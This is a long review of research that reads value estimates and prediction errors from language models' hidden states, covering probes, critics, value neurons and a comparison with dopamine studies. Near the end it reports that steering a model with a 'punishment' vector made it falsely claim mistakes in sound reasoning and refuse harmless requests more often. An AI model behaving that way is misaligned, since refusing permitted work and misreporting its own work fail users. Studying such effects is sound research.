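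This critic received only the prompt, but the probe also received a finished attempt, which is strong evidence of how hard the prompt is. In a separate test on mathematics, the probe's correlation was 0.57 with the prompt's hidden states alone, 0.82 with the reasoning states alone and 0.83 with every input. The prompt-only result is below the critic's 0.68, although the two tests differ somewhat in set-up. Given the same input, the probe may need fewer resources than a critic without being more accurate. A few thousand examples are also very few for training a network with billions of parameters, and a critic with a correlation of 0.06 has learned almost nothing.

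In the same test, most of the probe's accuracy could be obtained from token entropy alone, which can be computed from the policy's output probabilities. Entropy alone reached 0.78. Adding hidden states from layer 1 raised this to 0.81, and adding those from layer 19 instead raised it to 0.83. Entropy is informative on this dataset because the policy tends to do badly on prompts where its token entropy is high.

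In a separate comparison with PPO, whose critic reads the partial response at every token, Choi and colleagues measured the performance of the trained policies, not the accuracy of the value estimates. POISE scored 58.1% on Qwen3-4B and 49.9% on OLMo, compared with 57.2% and 49.3% for PPO. The lead on Qwen3-4B comes entirely from two logic-puzzle benchmarks, and PPO did slightly better on average over the other 15. A linear readout can thus replace a full critic with little or no loss in performance. Ordinary critics learn little beyond prompt difficulty, so this result could hold even if the hidden states contained no other information about expected reward.

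### Forecasts before the first token

Other groups read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the policy has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's hidden states separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. On trivia questions, the score predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.83 for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

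Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a value function of the kind used for critics. They sampled responses, fitted a two-layer network to minimise the squared TD errors along them, and read the value at the end of the prompt. They counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also accepts images, the AUC for separating easy from hard questions was 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, both general question-answering benchmarks. It was 0.73 on StrategyQA and 0.67 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

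Most of these probes predict whether an answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues also tried open-ended tasks in which a reward model scored each response from 0 to 100, and tested whether the probe could predict beforehand if the score would be above 50. The AUC was 0.83 and 0.86 for two models on one dataset, and 0.92 and 0.75 on another. Hidden states can therefore help predict both a reward model's score and the result of a программatic check, but a score above 50 may simply mean that the response was good.

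Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a coding task would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88 over 444 tasks. Di Cicco limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting whether a solution will fit.

Probes of the prompt predict success less well when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort and predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, which suggests some of the information remained in a less linear form. But on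 a second dataset, where the target was the success rate itself, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe. With long reasoning, more of the outcome also depends on what the model writes after the prompt, and a probe of the prompt has no access to that text.

### Scoring finished answers

Hidden states can also serve in place of a reward model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a scorer called SWIFT from a single linear layer. At each token t it reads the hidden states from all the policy's layers and outputs a score r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

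R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each, labelled right or wrong. They then tested it by best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the scorer picks one. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B was right 47.2% of the time with one answer. With 64 answers to choose from, accuracy rose to 62.6% using SWIFT, which has about 270,000 parameters for this model, and to 53.4% using the best of six reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

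SWIFT had the advantage of training on the same model's answers to questions from the same dataset. To control for this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the reward models on the same kind of data. Averaged over three policies and three values of N, SWIFT scored 57.5% on MATH and the fine-tuned reward model scored 51.1%. On GSM8K the scores were closer, at 89.0% and 88.4%. A version of SWIFT that used the policy's output scores for each token instead of its hidden states averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best reward model.

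### What else a probe could be reading

Many uses of a probe require only accurate forecasts. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, used their probes to send each question to a suitable model, and matched the best single model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost. But the claim that a policy holds an estimate of its own expected reward also depends on where the probe's accuracy comes from.

The make-up of a dataset can by itself give a probe high accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that mixes easy questions about events before the end of a model's training data with questions about later events. The model gets the first group right and the second wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To address this, the paper adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong,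 and tests the probe on earlier events alone. It also compares each probe with a classifier that sees only the question's year, subject, length and keywords, and attributes only the probe's improvement over that classifier to the hidden states.

The remaining improvement varies widely. The table gives AUCs for several probes and for predictors that use no hidden states. TF-IDF represents a text by its words, with more weight on rare ones.

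| Task and model | Probe | Predictor without hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.85 (text embedding) |
| Locating cities, same model, both trained on trivia | 0.73 | 0.66 (text embedding) |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.64 (TF-IDF) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (same study) | 0.91 | 0.86 (TF-IDF) |
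| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (same study) | 0.81 | 0.83 (TF-IDF) |
| Code, Qwen3-4B (Di Cicco) | 0.88 | 0.66 (prompt length) |

Di Cicco also removed the part of each hidden dimension that prompt length predicts, and the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. This rules out length as the main explanation, but not topic or wording. The TF-IDF results on the same code benchmark show that wording alone can predict success well for other models. The mathematics result is stronger evidence that hidden states hold information beyond the wording, since the probe there predicts much better than wording alone.

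Confidence is harder to separate from expected reward because the two usually agree. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, questions that models answered with "I don't know" lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond those the models attempted and got wrong. Some high-scoring wrong answers were near misses, such as one model's dating of A. A. Milne's birth to 1892 instead of 1882. These results fit a direction that represents confidence at least as well as one that represents correctness. However, Zhu and colleagues' probe separated easy from hard MMBench questions better than the consistency of sampled answers did, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.81 respectively for the Qwen model. Consistency is one measure of confidence, so the probe seems to use something more. But the probe was trained on correctness labels, unlike the consistency measure, so it could also have learned which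 kinds of question the model gets confidently wrong.

### Comparisons within one prompt

Like explained variance, an AUC computed over many prompts can be high just because the probe separates easy prompts from hard ones. In the earlier example, where the policy solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a probe that outputs only the prompt's success rate has an AUC of 0.95, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same prompt the same score.

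Best-of-N selection removes this advantage because every candidate answers the same question. SWIFT's gains must therefore come from differences between responses, which makes them better evidence of response-level information than most of the AUCs above. But the gains still concern finished answers, and a forecast of value has to work halfway through one. SWIFT often gave extreme scores to tokens such as "answer" and "boxed" and to the end-of-text marker, so it may partly detect whether an answer finished normally.

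*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe on hidden states can predict if an answer will be right before the answer states a result. The models it studies pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, hidden states alone had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for token probabilities and features of the question together. Adding the hidden states to a baseline that included the question features raised the AUC by about 0.05. In 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe picked the right one 71% of the time, which prompt difficulty cannot explain. But a TF-IDF predictor that read the same 48 tokens of text picked it 76% of the time. In 78% of the pairs, the right answer stated its result later than the wrong one, so both predictors may have detected how close the model was to finishing.

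Position in the response can confound a probe in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will make that run succeed. Copying states from early in the chain works more often, so a probe could do well by learning only each state's position. As a control, the paper trains a second probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position. This probe can learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual states. The original probes' AUC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. The same control would suit a value probe that reads many points along a response, if the shuffling also kept each prompt's success rate fixed.

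### Transfer, retraining and intervention

If a policy has one general estimate of its chances, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction transferred well to several kinds of factual question, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 for locating cities and 0.68 to 0.83 for birth years. The text-embedding predictor beat the direction on trivia for five of the six models but did much worse on cities, so the hidden states held information that the wording of trivia questions did not supply. On GSM8K, the direction's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60, close to guessing. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, which suggests that the cues differ between tasks. Zhu and colleagues' value function still had an AUC of 0.89 when they trained it on ScienceQA and tested it on MMBench, but only 0.66 when they trained it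 on StrategyQA and tested it on another set of common-sense questions.

Value also depends on the policy, so a reading of value should change when the policy does, while a reading of how hard people find a problem should not. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, using human students' results. Probes predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased, the success probe's predictions moved away from human difficulty, and at every effort level they predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. This is good evidence that the success probe reads something specific to the model.

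In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes at successive checkpoints of a GRPO run. As the policy improved, a probe for difficulty to humans became more accurate, while a probe for difficulty to language models became less accurate. The labels for the second probe came from the past results of many other models, so its decline does not show that the policy stopped encoding its own chance of success. Choi and colleagues tested this more directly with POISE. Every 40 steps, they compared its predictions with 8 fresh rollouts per prompt, and the accuracy held steady throughout training. Because POISE keeps refitting its probe, this shows that value can still be read from the hidden states, but not that the same direction continues to represent it. Testing that would require freezing the probe and checking whether its predictions rise on prompts the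 policy has learned to solve.

None of these checks shows that the policy uses the information, so Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along their direction for human difficulty. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on MATH problems of every difficulty and shortened responses, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, while the steered model wrote code and found the right answer. The vector affects behaviour, but perhaps by stopping repetition or encouraging code, without changing any forecast. Xu and colleagues intervened more selectively by ablating single neurons that predict value.

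A sharper test would target behaviour that should depend on a forecast. On the primes problem, researchers could raise the estimate just after the model leaves out (2, 17) and see whether it rechecks its list less often. They could add random vectors of the same size for comparison. If the policy uses the estimate, the model should recheck less often but still add two primes as accurately as before.

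## Prediction errors in dopamine cells and in language models

Xu and colleagues searched hidden states for both value and the prediction error, which is the change in value from one step to the next. They report that a few coordinates carry each quantity, and call them value neurons and dopamine neurons. The second name comes from brain cells whose firing resembles a TD error. Neuroscientists have studied those cells for decades, and their experiments show what evidence a similar claim about a language model needs.

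### How the response moves from the juice to the light

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys with the errors that TD learning produces. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes the basic experiment, in which a light came on and the monkey then received juice. At first the cells fired faster only when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster at the light instead of the juice, and their firing dipped if no juice followed.

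TD learning reproduces this pattern. Give the juice a reward of 1. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the value just before it is 0. Once the monkey has learned that juice follows, the value after the light is 1. The formula δ = r + V(new) − V(old) then gives these errors:

| Moment | Before training | After training, juice arrives | After training, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
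| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The errors also drive learning. After each trial, the light's value changes by a fraction of the error at the juice. If the fraction is one half, the error at the light is 0, 0.5 and 0.75 on the first three trials, while the error at the juice is 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

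The juice stays the same throughout training, so a cell that only signaled reward would respond to it equally before and after. The fading response is therefore the main evidence that the cells signal a prediction error.

*Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine cells as sending a global prediction error signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, where it supports learning. The prediction errors in PPO also support learning, but the training software computes them outside the policy and uses them to change the policy's weights. A prediction error inside the policy's hidden states would have no such built-in role, because the weights stay fixed while the model generates text.

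### The dispute over retrospective learning

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, argue that dopamine only sometimes resembles a prediction error. TD learning works forwards from a cue to predict the reward that will follow. In their alternative, when something important happens, the animal looks back to check which earlier events preceded it more often than chance would explain.

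Suppose a light appears in 10% of short time windows and 90% of rewards follow a light. The light then precedes rewards more often than chance, by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The animal can still use Bayes' rule to predict rewards from the light. If 10% of windows lead to a reward, the chance of a reward after a light is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1, or 90%. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. A cue that reliably precedes reward becomes such an event, so dopamine responds to it, as TD learning also predicts.

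Jeong and colleagues tested the accounts against each other by giving mice sugar water at random times without any cue and measuring dopamine release. A simple TD model predicts that the response will stay level or shrink with experience, because the first reward is already a complete surprise. The response instead grew with experience, as the retrospective account predicts.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with another experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour predicted water. One group then received extra water between trials with no warning, while another received extra water after a second odour. Many rewards now came without the first odour in both groups, so learning by looking back from each reward to what preceded it would weaken that odour's link to water in both. But the dopamine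 response to the first odour fell mainly in the group that got no warning.

A TD model can explain this result if it treats the wait between trials as a state with its own value. When unannounced water may arrive at any moment, waiting already has value, so the odour raises the value by less. Much of the dispute is about such modelling choices, because the predictions of TD learning depend on which states the animal distinguishes. An experiment can therefore rule out one TD model without ruling out all of them.

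The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* covers a more direct experiment by Naoshige Uchida, who co-wrote the reply, and his colleagues. Natural rewards activate many parts of the brain, which makes it hard to isolate the dopamine circuit, so the team gave mice an odour paired with direct stimulation of their dopamine fibres instead of with water. Over time, cells in the area that receives the dopamine responded more strongly to the odour. This fits TD learning, though a growing response to a cue would also fit other learning rules.

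*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews evidence that dopamine errors carry information beyond value. If so, a dopamine cell could respond when one flavour of juice replaces another that the animal likes just as much. Individual cells also differ in how optimistic their predictions are.

The shift of the dopamine response from juice to the light that predicts it is well established, as is the dip in firing when expected juice doesn't come. Independent teams have replicated both findings in rodents, but the algorithm that produces them is less certain. Similarly, an activation in a language model can resemble a temporal-difference (TD) error even though the model computes something else.

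### Prediction errors while learning from a prompt

The closest parallel in a language model comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B three tasks to learn from the prompt alone. In the first, Llama makes a choice that leads to a second situation, where it can earn a reward, and the prompt lists the results of earlier attempts. In the second, the prompt shows the moves of an agent learning to find a reward on a grid, and Llama predicts the next move. In the third, which has no rewards, Llama sees a walk through a network of linked points and predicts the next point. TD learning can also do this if it forecasts future locations instead of future rewards.

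Llama learned all three tasks. Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states and compared the resulting features with the values and TD errors of a conventional learning algorithm. Some features matched the TD errors closely.

Such a match can be misleading because the reward is part of the error. If the expected reward is about the same on every trial, the TD error is roughly the reward minus a constant, so a feature that registers only the reward will correlate with it almost perfectly. As with the monkeys, the informative comparison is between equal rewards that followed different value estimates. A feature that tracks the TD error should respond strongly to a reward of 1 when the value estimate was 0.1 and weakly when it was 0.9.

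Demircan and colleagues also set the features to zero, which made Llama's behaviour worse and weakened the match between later layers and the learning algorithm's values. This result is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that Llama was using the features for the task.

The reward in these experiments was text in the prompt. Llama had never received reward training on these tasks, and its weights did not change while it solved them. The features therefore track rewards that an agent earns within the prompt, not the score that a grader would give Llama's response, and in the grid task the agent is not Llama. A model can predict a learning agent's moves more easily if it keeps track of what the agent has learned, so ordinary next-token training could produce features that look like TD errors. Finding such features in a fine-tuned model would not show that reward training had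 created them.

### How the value neurons were selected

Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that make up a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, the base of several of their models, has 3,584 of these for each token at each layer, so 1% is about 36 neurons.

Their argument for expecting so few starts from Bayes' rule. If h is the hidden state and the reward R is 1 or 0, then

logit P(R = 1 | h) = log [p(h | R = 1) / p(h | R = 0)] + log [P(R = 1) / P(R = 0)].

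Only the first term on the right depends on h, and it is a single number. A few neurons could therefore hold everything the state reveals about success, but the number could also be a weighted sum over all 3,584 coordinates. Xu and colleagues use the superposition hypothesis to explain why a few neurons would hold it. According to this hypothesis, models give frequently used, important features dedicated representations. They present this as motivation and leave the question to be settled by experiment.

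They trained a separate probe for each layer. It reads the hidden state at every token, passes it through 1,024 intermediate units and outputs one value. Training minimises the sum of squared TD errors along each response,

Σ (γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}))²,

plus the squared difference between the reward and the last value. The discount factor γ is 0.99999, close enough to 1 to ignore here.

This loss can favour values that change too gradually. Suppose a half-finished response is equally likely to reach a state from which it always succeeds or one from which it always fails. The true values are 0.5, followed by 1 or 0, and the sum of squared errors is 0.5² = 0.25. If the probe outputs 0.75 or 0.25 at the second state, it splits the jump into two steps of 0.25, and the sum falls to 0.125. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the newer value as a fixed target while it adjusts the older one.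 If the probe's training adjusts both, its values will understate sudden changes. The order of the values can still be right, so the effect on AUC may be small.

To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They tested the reduced probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUC stayed about the same as they removed more inputs, even when only 1% were left. They repeated the test on models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters and on mathematics, science questions, coding and instruction following.

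A small set of coordinates is therefore enough for the probe. This doesn't show that the information exists only there, since hidden states often repeat the same information in many coordinates, and a different 1% might work nearly as well. The ranking also doesn't account for how much each coordinate varies, and one that varies a lot can affect the output strongly even with a small weight.

### Value neurons and question length

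Xu and colleagues used value neurons to predict, before a model responded, whether it would succeed. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across four models and two benchmarks, with an average of 0.67. A linear probe on the full hidden state averaged 0.60, and question length, which requires neither a probe nor a model, averaged 0.62. In the table, MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

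| Model | MATH500, value neurons | MATH500, question length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. On MATH500, the value neurons' AUC was only 0.03 higher than length's on average. Xu and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the data, which left 100 MATH500 problems for testing. With 100 problems, a single AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

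The comparison also favours the value neurons because their AUCs come from the best pruning level, whereas question length has no setting to tune. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate performance unless the choice is made on separate data.

These results come from layers 2 to 4, near the start of each model. A model can hardly have worked out how to solve a competition problem by then, but it could already have encoded the problem's length, its topic or certain symbols. On ARC, length does little better than chance for three of the four models, so the value neurons there must reflect something else, though that could still be the wording.

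A probe that Xu and colleagues trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B also worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length. The transfer shows that the probe does not depend on details of MATH500, but long problems are harder in both sets, so the probe may be relying partly on length.

At the last token of a finished response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 for four models on a third mathematics set, Minerva Math. By then the hidden state can reflect the whole answer, including whether it ended normally. Xu and colleagues interpret the high AUC as evidence that value neurons carry reward information throughout the response, but the two tests cover only the beginning and the end, and a forecast of value is most useful in between.

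### The same coordinates before reward training

If reward training created the value neurons, the model should not have them before that training. Xu and colleagues fitted probes to Qwen2.5-7B and to two models that other groups had trained from it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured the overlap between two sets of neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

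For the top 1% of neurons (36 per set), the base model's overlap with the two trained models was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. The base model shared about 16 neurons with each trained model, where chance would give fewer than one. The two trained models overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.24.

Nearly half of the top neurons in each trained model were already top neurons in the base model, before reward training. This agrees with the Llama experiments, in which features resembling TD errors appeared without any reward training on the tasks. It also weakens the idealised argument that good policies must encode value because they maximise reward, since the base model had not yet been trained to maximise this reward.

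The overlap does not show that the neurons represent value in all three models. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal structure unchanged, including which coordinates have unusually large activations. A probe biased towards those coordinates would select many of the same ones before and after fine-tuning, whatever they represent.

### The probe for prediction errors

To find the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divided each response into paragraphs and took the change in rollout value over each paragraph as its prediction error. At the end of the last paragraph, they used the actual reward instead of a rollout value. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state at the end of each paragraph, and selected the neurons with the same pruning procedure.

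They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated value by more than 0.3. With this threshold, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the measured error averaged 0.28 across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. The average was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 with 0.2 and 0.19 with 0.4.

A correlation of 0.28 is modest. If the probe detected only the direction of a change, and rises were as common as falls, it would rank a large rise above a large fall about two times in three. Averaging over all layers may hide better results in some of them. Rollout noise also lowers the correlation. A higher threshold should reduce that problem, but the result was worse at 0.4 than at 0.3, possibly because stricter thresholds leave less data.

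The filter also removes an important part of the comparison with dopamine cells, which do not respond when a reward arrives as expected. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a mathematical answer hardly change the value, so a neuron that signals prediction errors should be quiet at most steps. Testing only large changes cannot show whether these neurons are. Because the 0.28 comes only from large changes, it is also not comparable with the correlation of about 0.2 that Liang and colleagues reported for their critic on steps of all sizes.

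The paper illustrates the idea with neuron 1517 in layer 5. Its activity peaks when the model finds a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and drops when the model makes a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. Such examples do not show how often the pattern occurs, and the neuron might instead respond to phrases that usually accompany a breakthrough or a mistake.

An early version of the paper selected dopamine neurons, including neuron 1517, by a different method. That method used responses that succeeded despite a low initial value and responses that failed despite a high one. A neuron scored well if its smoothed activity had a high peak somewhere in the surprising successes and a deep trough somewhere in the surprising failures. Any neuron whose activity rises and falls slowly is likely to have both, and the score did not check whether the peaks were lower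 in failures or the troughs shallower in successes. The current version's rollout values are a much better target because they measure where the chance of success changed.

An experiment closer to the dopamine experiments with juice and light would show the model the same step both when it is expected and when it is surprising. On the primes problem, a model that lists the pairs in order is likely to write (2, 17), so writing it hardly changes the value. If the model has already skipped the pair and then catches the mistake, the same few tokens raise the value from 0.1 to nearly 1. A neuron that signals prediction errors should respond strongly only in the second case.

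### Choosing paragraphs with the error probe

A search experiment provides the best evidence that the error probe has learned something about individual steps. At each paragraph boundary, the model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Xu and colleagues report 77.8% accuracy on held-out MATH500 problems with this method, compared with 72.2% when they chose among the four at random. Scoring each candidate by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the base model gave 75.0%.

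As in best-of-N selection, information about which problems are easy cannot improve the probe's choices. The probe also only has to rank the options correctly to choose well, even if its values are inaccurate.

The 5.6-point gain is small in absolute terms, at about six more correct answers on 100 test problems, although it is an average over three runs. A probe that Xu and colleagues trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%.

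The probe might still be choosing candidates based on simple features of the text, such as its length or whether it contains a final answer. Comparing the probe with a scorer that uses only the text would show what the hidden states add.

### What happens when the value neurons are set to zero

In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500. They did this separately for layers 2 to 5. The table gives the averages.

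| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Selected by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Selected by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% |
| Selected by a value probe that predicts only the final reward | 66.4% |
| Value neurons, from the probe that minimises TD errors | 20.3% |

The value neurons clearly matter to this model's performance. Removing those in layer 5 left the model with 6 correct answers out of 500 (1.2%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are necessary for reasoning and specifically related to reward.

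The size of the drop gives reason to doubt that the effect is specific. A model that lost only its forecast of success might give up too early or fail to recheck its work, but it should still add two primes correctly. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the ablation damaged something much more basic. Measuring the model's fluency, or its success at simple copying, would help identify what it lost.

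*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) shows that a model can depend heavily on a few neurons, which the paper calls keystone neurons. Ablating them makes the model collapse completely. Ablating the same number of random neurons from the same kinds of module does not, and ablating the neurons with the largest parameters does less damage. The value neurons show the same pattern against similar controls, so these controls can show that a set of neurons is unusually important, but not what the neurons represent.

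The comparison with the next-token probe gives less support than it appears to. Removing the neurons that this probe ranked highest did not hurt performance, even though the model's task is to predict the next token, so the same information must remain available elsewhere. A neuron's high rank therefore does not reliably show that the model needs it.

The two value probes learned to forecast the same reward, yet removing the neurons selected by one lowered performance by 55 points, and removing those selected by the other lowered it by 9. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that training on TD errors finds neurons more important to reasoning. But the TD loss penalises every change from one token to the next, so it may instead favour coordinates that stay nearly constant throughout a response. If some of these are also large, later layers may need them to keep other activations at the right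 scale. Setting them to zero would then disrupt the whole model without removing a specific forecast.

The current version of the paper adds controls that address part of this concern. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons with four kinds of unusual activation or weight that earlier research had found, including extremely large activations. MATH500 accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the most damaging of the four and by 38.2 points for the value neurons. ARC accuracy fell by 16.0 points for the value neurons. Known outliers therefore do not explain the whole effect, at least in that layer.

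A gentler intervention would replace each value neuron's activation with its average over many responses. This would remove the variation needed for any forecast but keep the neuron's usual level. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* includes a related test that sets keystone neurons to their average activation over a response. If accuracy still collapsed after such a replacement, a change in the value neurons' usual level would not be enough to explain the collapse.

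To test whether value neurons affect dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues also set the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero. The peaks and troughs of neuron 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect. This ablation is twenty times as large as the one that had disabled the 7-billion-parameter model, although this test used a 14-billion-parameter model. Damage on that scale could change the behavior of almost any neuron in a later layer.

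The paper's list of limitations is more cautious than its main text. It describes the ablation results as preliminary and gives two possible confounds: large activations, and the chance that a probe trained on different sampled responses would select different neurons. Nell Watson carried out an independent, pre-registered replication, which the paper acknowledges without reporting the results.

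## The direction for things going well or badly

Xu and colleagues searched the hidden states for a forecast of reward. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) instead trained language models on a task where little except the reward distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one, and measured how the hidden states differed between the two. The difference lies along a direction that also affects a model's tone, confidence and willingness to help on unrelated tasks. They call this direction a functional welfare axis and interpret a model's position on it as an estimate of how well the model is doing at its goals. This is close to the definition of value, but they took most of their readings at the moment of success or failure, when a forecast and a record of the outcome look the same.

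### A maze of neutral symbols

The task is a maze on a grid, with an emoji in every cell. Han and colleagues used emoji of a set square, a card index and a receipt because none of them has pleasant or unpleasant associations. Moving onto a set square ("Gold") earns a positive reward, and moving onto a card index ("Mold") earns a negative one. Moving onto a receipt ("Path") earns a very small negative reward, which favours short routes. The names Gold, Mold and Path never appear in the model's input. At each turn, the model is given its position and the emoji to the north, east, south and west, and it answers with one letter. A cell turns into Mold once the model has visited it, so going back to it earns a negative reward.

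Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of research on feeling-like states in language models, describes how the vectors were made. After training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Han and colleagues recorded its hidden state at the token where it chose the last move of a route. The reward vector is

v_Gold = a_Gold − ½ (a_Mold + a_Path),

where each a is the average hidden state over routes that ended on that kind of square. Exchanging Gold and Mold gives the punishment vector, v_Mold. The same recipe applied to the model before maze training gives a pair of control vectors.

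The reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions, partly because of the subtraction used to compute them. Even if the model represented Gold and Mold as unrelated, with their averages equally far from the Path average in perpendicular directions, the formula would give the two vectors a cosine similarity of −0.8, where −1 means exactly opposite. To remove this effect, Han and colleagues also subtracted the Path average alone, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

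To see what the vectors represent, the researchers passed them through the model's output layer and checked which tokens each one makes more likely. The punishment vector promotes words for failure and impossibility. They also compared both vectors with emotion vectors from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, whose main dimension runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The reward vector fell on the pleasant side and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side.

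The maze axis is only slightly aligned with the emotion dimension. Williams reports a cosine similarity of 0.12, so the emotion dimension accounts for about 1.4% of the axis's squared length. Random directions in the 2,560-dimensional space of Qwen3-4B's hidden states would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. But hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, which makes larger chance similarities more common. The control vectors are therefore a better comparison, and they did not fall on opposite sides in this way.

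### Steering, and a direction the model already had

Han and colleagues next added the vectors to the hidden states while the models did other tasks. With the punishment vector, a model answered questions about its own state and about the maze emoji in more negative terms. On GSM8K problems, it interrupted sound reasoning to claim it had made mistakes, sometimes in endless loops. It gave "True" a lower probability when asked whether its answer to a factual question was correct, and it refused harmless requests more often. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

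Lowering the model's forecast of success could produce most of this, since rechecking work or declining a task makes sense when success is unlikely. It could even explain the loops, because a check that finds no mistake should normally raise the forecast again, but steering keeps it low whatever the check finds.

The results held when the rewarded and punished emoji were swapped, so they do not depend on a hidden association between set squares and success. They also held across model sizes, model families and training algorithms. They largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example moves and receives no reward. Learning which moves are right therefore seems to be enough to produce the direction, so its presence does not show that a model was trained with rewards.

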